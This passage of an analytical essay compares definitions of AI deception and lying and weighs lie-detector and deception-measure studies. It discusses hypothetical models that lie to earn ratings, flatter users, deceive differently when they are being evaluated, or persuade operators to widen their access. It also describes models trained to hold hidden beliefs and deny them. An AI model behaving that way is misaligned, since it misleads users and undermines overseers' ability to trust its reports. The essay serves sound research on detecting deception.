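Tarsney thinks we should hold AI systems to stricter standards than people. We tolerate a lawyer who claims to be confident of a client's innocence but isn't, and a carmaker that advertises its own safety award but not a rival's better one. An AI system that talks to millions of people could do much more damage in the same way. Tarsney's definition is therefore meant to cover conduct that we wouldn't ordinarily call deceptive in a human.

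Dung (2025), in *A Two-Step, Multidimensional Account of Deception in Language Models*, first sets a minimal condition for being able to deceive. The system must be able to cause false beliefs, or keep others from forming true ones, and must do so because those false beliefs help it achieve its goals. A system has a goal in this sense if ascribing one helps explain or predict what it does. Systems that meet the condition can differ in five ways: how skilfully they deceive, how they learn to deceive, how inclined they are to do it, how explicitly they represent what they are doing, and how much they know about their own situation.

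Thormann, in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, wants to put belief and desire back into the definition without claiming that machines have minds. Thormann defines generalised beliefs and desires as states that together guide behaviour, so that a system with the belief that p and the desire that q tends to do what would bring about q if p were true. It must be possible to change the system's behaviour by changing either state while keeping the other. The states must also exist because they guide behaviour in this way, whether a designer intended that or training favoured it.

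A thermostat barely qualifies, with its temperature reading as the belief and its target setting as the desire. A table doesn't qualify, and neither does an animal's alarm call that always triggers flight, because the information that a predator is near is never separate from the urge to run.

A system strategically deceives someone, on Thormann's definition, if three conditions hold:

1. Its behaviour leads her to believe something false, or keeps her from learning the truth.
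2. It has the generalised belief that what she comes to believe is false.
3. It behaves this way because it has a generalised desire that she believe the falsehood, together with a generalised belief that the behaviour will make her believe it.

This definition replaces belief and intention in the traditional definition of deception with weaker states. A thermostat can't meet it, because a thermostat has no beliefs about what others believe.

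### Telling deception from error

Thormann objects mainly that Tarsney's and Dung's definitions fail the error condition, which requires a definition to distinguish deception from honest mistakes. For example, a student whose phone shows the wrong date tells a friend that it is Tuesday. He laughs at her, and she shows him the phone to make him stop. He now falsely believes that it is Tuesday. The student has only made a mistake, but she meets both definitions because she has moved him away from what he would believe with better information, and his false belief serves her goal of not looking foolish.

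Thormann's example for machines involves a seahorse emoji. Unicode, the standard that determines which emoji exist, does not include one, but people on several internet forums discuss it as if it existed. A language model trained on those forums represents the emoji as real, just as it represents Paris as the capital of France. When a user asks whether there is a seahorse emoji, the model answers that there is. The user asks for a source, the model links to a forum post, and the user is convinced.

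The answer is deceptive on Tarsney's definition, since the user wouldn't have believed it after seeing all the public information. It also meets Dung's condition if the model has the goal of satisfying users and backs up its answers because that convinces them. It doesn't meet Thormann's, because the model has no generalised belief that the answer is false.

The example is a stronger objection to Tarsney's definition than to Dung's. A model that cites sources to convince users would have done the same for a true answer, so one could say in Dung's defense that it cited them because being believed serves its goals, whether or not the answer is true. Dung also accepts that in systems that have beliefs, those beliefs matter more than goals. Thormann concedes that neither definition was meant to cover strategic deception, since Tarsney defines deceptive statements and Dung defines a minimal capacity.

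Researchers also have practical reasons to want the error condition. *Did you lie?* gives the example of a model trained to say that the sky is green. The model might still represent the sky as blue, might now represent it as green, or might produce the sentence as a reflex. A lie detector that does not flag the statement has failed in the first case but may be working correctly in the other two. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), which compares research on AI scheming with earlier attempts to teach apes language, advises researchers to be cautious about using words like "deception" unless they can establish that the model privately kept an accurate representation of the truth.

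### Finding out what a model believes

That is often very hard to establish. Hopkins and colleagues, like many others, looked for contradictions between a model's neutral answers and what it said under pressure. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, by three researchers at Google DeepMind, shows how this method can mislead.

Researchers told Google's model Gemini that it was Qwen, a different model. Gemini stuck to this so firmly that they think the prompt probably changed what it believed about itself. If so, its claim to be Qwen was an honest mistake. In another scenario, from the MASK benchmark, Gemini was given the role of a secret service agent whom the President asked about a possible security breach. It assured the President that every document was safe, but it also described its ramrod posture and steady voice, as a novelist would. When the researchers added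 a request to stop role-playing after prompts from this benchmark, Gemini almost always went back to being Gemini, so it may never have been trying to fool anyone.

A simple comparison with Gemini's neutral answers would count both statements as lies, and neither clearly is one.

The DeepMind researchers explain the difficulty by comparing models with animals. If we know what an animal wants and see what it does, we can often work out what it believes. A dog that wants the food on the table but leaves it alone until the room is empty probably believes that someone would stop it. Researchers are unsure about a language model's goals as well as its beliefs, and a model that only writes text does little besides make statements.

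*Did you lie?* describes a way to get round part of this, which is to train Qwen models to hold a hidden belief, for instance that the user is a woman, and to deny it when asked. The researchers then asked for a French translation of a sentence about going to the bakery, in which the verb and adjective endings depend on the speaker's gender. The model used the feminine endings, but told a user who asked directly that it had no information about gender. On new indirect questions like this, one version of the model behaved as if it had the belief 60 per cent of the time, and a later version 78 per cent.

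The paper acknowledges that testing lie detectors is circular. Anyone who can prove that a model believes the opposite of what it says has already detected the lie, so detectors get tested only on lies that some method can catch. The researchers confirmed the hidden beliefs mainly by reading the models' written reasoning, and a judge that read the same reasoning scored 0.82, where guessing scores 0.5. Detectors that used the models' internal activity or answer probabilities typically scored between 0.81 and 0.85 on models prompted to lie, but they scored between 0.50 and 0.65 on the specially trained models.

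Some researchers conclude that the definition should leave out the model's mind. *ASSERT* (2026), a method for auditing chatbots, allows only the transcript and any facts or documents supplied with it as evidence. It counts a statement as deceptive if it conflicts with that evidence, or if it presents something as true, checked or settled when the evidence doesn't support that. *ASSERT* calls a requirement of intent "unusable" because a transcript doesn't reveal intent. The seahorse answer would presumably count as deceptive if the auditors had the list of emoji.

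This is a sensible rule for an audit but a weak argument about what deception is. Doctors without a reliable test for a disease may treat everyone who has the symptoms, but they don't conclude that the symptoms are the disease.

### Four cases

The definitions of lying differ on four kinds of case. The first is an honest error, as in the seahorse answer. The second is an accidental truth, as in the statement by Kneer's robot receptionist when the manager really has gone out. In the third, a bald-faced lie, a hypothetical chatbot denies having deleted a file while the user is looking at the log, because denials have earned it better ratings. In the fourth, trained flattery, a hypothetical model calls a hopeless business plan brilliant because users rewarded praise during its training.

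| Case | Evans and colleagues | *Did you lie?* | Huan and colleagues | Survey evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest error | Not a lie | Not a lie | Not a lie | Humans: usually not a lie. Machines: none |
| Accidental truth | Not a lie | A lie by the judge's instructions, not by the main text | Not a lie | Most people say that both the human and the robot lied |
| Bald-faced lie | A lie | A lie, if the chatbot represents the denial as false | A lie, on the same condition | Humans: a lie. Machines: none |
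| Trained flattery | A lie | A lie only if the model represents the plan as bad | A lie only if the model knows better | None |

The definitions of deception divide the cases differently:

| Case | Tarsney | Dung | Thormann | Survey evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest error | Deceptive | Deceptive, on Thormann's reading | Not deceptive | Machines: none, only Thormann's intuition |
| Accidental truth | Not deceptive | Not deceptive | Attempted deception at most | Few people say that the guest was deceived |
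| Bald-faced lie | Not deceptive, if the user's belief stays put | Not deceptive | Attempted deception at most | Humans: most see an intention to deceive in some studies, but not in Pinocchio's case. Machines: none |
| Trained flattery | Deceptive | Deceptive, on Thormann's reading | Deceptive only if the model adapts it to what the user will believe | None |

All three definitions of lying exclude the seahorse answer, but for different reasons. *Did you lie?* excludes it because the model represents the answer as true. Evans and colleagues look at how the answer depends on the evidence. If people on the forums had written that there was no seahorse emoji, the model would have given that answer instead, so nothing selected the falsehood for the model's benefit. Because the official list of emoji is public, they could still object to the answer as a "negligent falsehood", their name for a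 statement that an AI system should have been able to recognise as probably false.

Most people's judgments about accidental truths fit the definitions of deception well but fit two of the definitions of lying badly. Most of Kneer's participants said that the robot had lied, and most said that it hadn't deceived the guest. An engineer has good reason to agree with them. A receptionist robot that contradicts its own information needs fixing whether or not the manager has just gone out for lunch, and a measure that counts only false statements would miss the fault when the robot's statement happened to be true. Evans and colleagues care mainly about the damage that false statements do, so it makes sense for them to consider whether a statement turns out to be true.

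The definitions differ most on flattery. Suppose a developer rewards a model for praise and penalises it for contradicting its own beliefs. The model could satisfy both demands by coming to believe that every plan is brilliant. Evans and colleagues call this strategic delusion, and it is their main objection to a standard that requires only honesty. Thormann briefly mentions the same possibility, describing a model with the useful but false generalised belief that every idea its user has is genius. Such a model isn't lying according to *Did you lie?*, and it isn't strategically deceiving anyone according to Thormann, but its users get the same bad advice as they would from a model that lied.

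Ordinary people might or might not call this lying. In Coleman and Kay's study of human speakers, statements that the speaker did not believe to be false averaged below the midpoint of the scale for lies. That suggests people would hesitate to call a salesman a liar if he had talked himself into believing in his product. But the salesman changed his own beliefs, whereas a developer changes the model's, and people might well call the developer dishonest.

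The DeepMind researchers leave flattery out of their definition for a different reason. Developers can measure flattery from a model's behaviour and train it away, so they don't need a tool that detects the model's intentions. This reasoning wouldn't apply to a model that knew about the measurements and was trying to defeat them.

### Whose intuitions?

Thormann argues that a definition of strategic deception should fit "pre-theoretic intuitions", which are fairly clear in the case of the student with the wrong date. Thormann's own intuition about the seahorse answer is that what the model represents as true matters more than whether the user's false belief serves the model's goals. The paper cites no survey of how people judge such cases.

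A survey could not easily settle whether the answer is strategically deceptive, because people outside AI research have no established use of that phrase. They could say whether the model had deceived the user, but if most of them said yes, that would not contradict Thormann, who allows that the answer may be deceptive in some minimal sense and denies only that it is strategically deceptive.

The paper also appeals to how researchers talk, quoting several who describe models as attempting to cause false beliefs, misleading people deliberately, or reasoning their way to deception. Researchers' usage is a fair basis for defining a technical term, but these quotations reflect the usage of one group, who worry about models that scheme against their developers. The audit rules in *ASSERT* are also researchers' usage, and they mention intention only to reject it.

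*Did you lie?* bases its view of ordinary usage partly on a dictionary. A footnote describes the paper's definition of lying as broader than everyday usage, which it says typically requires an intention to deceive. The experiments about human liars make that requirement doubtful, because most participants said that Pinocchio lied to the police without intending to deceive them. The paper's definition may therefore be closer to ordinary judgment than the footnote suggests.

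In *AI Deception*, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) tie their definition to ordinary judgment more directly than anyone else. They define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth, without requiring that AI systems literally have beliefs or goals. They say the relevant question for managing risk is whether a system shows patterns of behaviour "that would be classified as deceptive in a human".

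It seems that researchers could run this test as a survey, by describing a person who did what the machine did and asking whether she was being deceptive. But they would have to decide what to say about her beliefs. If she says that there is a seahorse emoji and links to a forum, participants will want to know whether she thought it was true. Their answers would then depend on her beliefs, which the definition was supposed to do without.

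### Danger without a mind

Tarsney has a good reply to anyone who finds the effect-based definition too broad. A system that can persuade voters to support an authoritarian, or persuade its operators to connect it to other computers, is dangerous "regardless of what's going on inside its head". It is still dangerous even if people's intuition is that it isn't really deceiving anyone.

Thormann agrees about the danger, but his comparison of two imaginary systems suggests that he thinks his kind of definition is better for detecting it. One system has generalised beliefs about what its listeners know and what would convince them, while the other sometimes misleads people but has no such beliefs. The first can adapt its story to each listener and to whether it is being evaluated. The second misleads only through reflexes or scattered errors. The first could, for example, use a strategy that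 Evans and colleagues describe, telling the truth to people who know a subject well and lying to those who don't, so that nobody who could expose the lie hears it.

That difference is real, but it doesn't show that the second system is safe. A model that tells every patient a common painkiller is harmless with alcohol could hurt many of them even if it has no theory of its listeners. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) makes a similar point about old poker-playing computers, which cost gamblers money whatever was going on inside them. According to the paper, a broad behavioural definition is useful for classifying risks but too coarse to explain why a model behaved as it did.

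Tarsney partly accepts this. In a footnote, Tarsney grants that once we settle on a theory of intention, it may be useful to find out whether a system has intentions, since a system that intends to deceive might mislead people in a wider range of circumstances. Tarsney also allows that mental states may matter to whether a system deserves blame, but rejects the idea that regulators should wait for philosophers to agree before they act on the effects.

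### Letting people choose the measure

One group of researchers did use human ratings to choose between measures of deception. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, had language models hold conversations in which one tried to persuade the other, for instance to view a house, give to charity or eat more healthily. They recruited 20 people to rate 60 of the conversations from 1 (least deceptive) to 5 (most deceptive), then compared the ratings with five automatic measures:

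| Measure | What it records | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Belief misalignment | How much further from the truth the listener ends up | 0.79 |
| Deceptive regret | How much the listener's beliefs change in any direction | 0.74 |
| Deception count | Share of statements that a judging model calls deceptive | 0.67 |
| Falsehood count | Share of statements that a judging model calls false | 0.61 |
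| Deception rating | A judging model's average rating from 1 to 5 | 0.58 |

To calculate belief misalignment, they took each fact about, say, the house and recorded how far the buyer's belief was from the truth. They added up these distances before and after the conversation, subtracted the first total from the second, and divided by the number of statements the seller had made. Suppose a house has no garage and no garden, and the buyer starts out thinking each is 50 per cent likely. After four statements from the seller, she thinks each is 90 per cent likely. The total distance has risen from 1.0 to 1.8, so the misalignment is 0.8 divided by 4, or 0.2.

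The measure resembles Tarsney's definition, except that it compares the listener's beliefs with the facts instead of with what she would conclude for herself. It doesn't depend on what the speaker believed. Since it agreed best with the human ratings, one might conclude that people don't care about the speaker's beliefs when they judge deception.

The experiment can't show that. The seller's instructions listed the true features of the house, so a seller who invented a garage had the right information and contradicted it. No sellers were misinformed, so a measure that ignores the speaker's beliefs had few opportunities to give a wrong result. Kneer's hotel experiment also lacked misinformed speakers.

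The ranking is also uncertain. If each correlation uses all 60 conversations, the 95 per cent confidence interval around 0.79 runs from about 0.67 to 0.87, which includes the correlations for the next two measures. The second-ranked measure would also fail as a definition, because it counts any change of belief, so a seller who corrected all of the buyer's mistakes would score as highly deceptive. It presumably did well because these sellers seldom corrected anyone. A measure can therefore correlate closely with people's judgments in one set of conversations and still be wrong as a definition.

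### If surveys went against the definitions

Evans and colleagues would have no reason to change their definition even if a large survey found that most people were willing to say the seahorse model had deceived its user, or unwilling to say a flattering chatbot had lied. They knowingly departed from ordinary usage, for reasons that survey results wouldn't affect. Tarsney wouldn't have a reason either, because that definition was meant to cover more than people ordinarily call deceptive. At most, the survey would give them a reason to choose a different word, and Tarsney already uses "misleading" for much of what the definition covers.

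*Did you lie?* could keep its definition for a similar reason. It tests whether a detector can find statements that contradict a model's beliefs, and such statements would exist even if nobody called them lies. Huan and colleagues' findings about attention heads would also stand, but the answer to their title's question, whether models can lie, might change. If people don't count a falsehood as a lie when the user requested it, naming Sydney on request doesn't show that a model can lie.

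A conflict with ordinary judgments would weaken Dung's case somewhat, because Dung argues for the account partly from its fit with current usage, but mainly from its usefulness for describing and explaining what systems do. Thormann would lose one of several arguments. The definition could still pick out the systems that adapt their falsehoods to their listeners, and researchers could still use it to decide what to look for inside a model, namely a representation of what the listener will come to believe.

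Only two of the proposals depend on how ordinary people judge these cases. Park and colleagues would have to stop calling a pattern of behaviour deceptive if people wouldn't call it deceptive in a human. Abdulhai and colleagues recommend their measure, belief misalignment, largely because it matches human ratings, so they would need a new one if it stopped matching. They could test the match by giving half of the sellers a false description of the house. Belief misalignment would be just as high for a seller who sincerely believed the house had a garage as for one who lied about it. If people rated the sincere seller as much less deceptive, the measure would need a condition about what the speaker believes.
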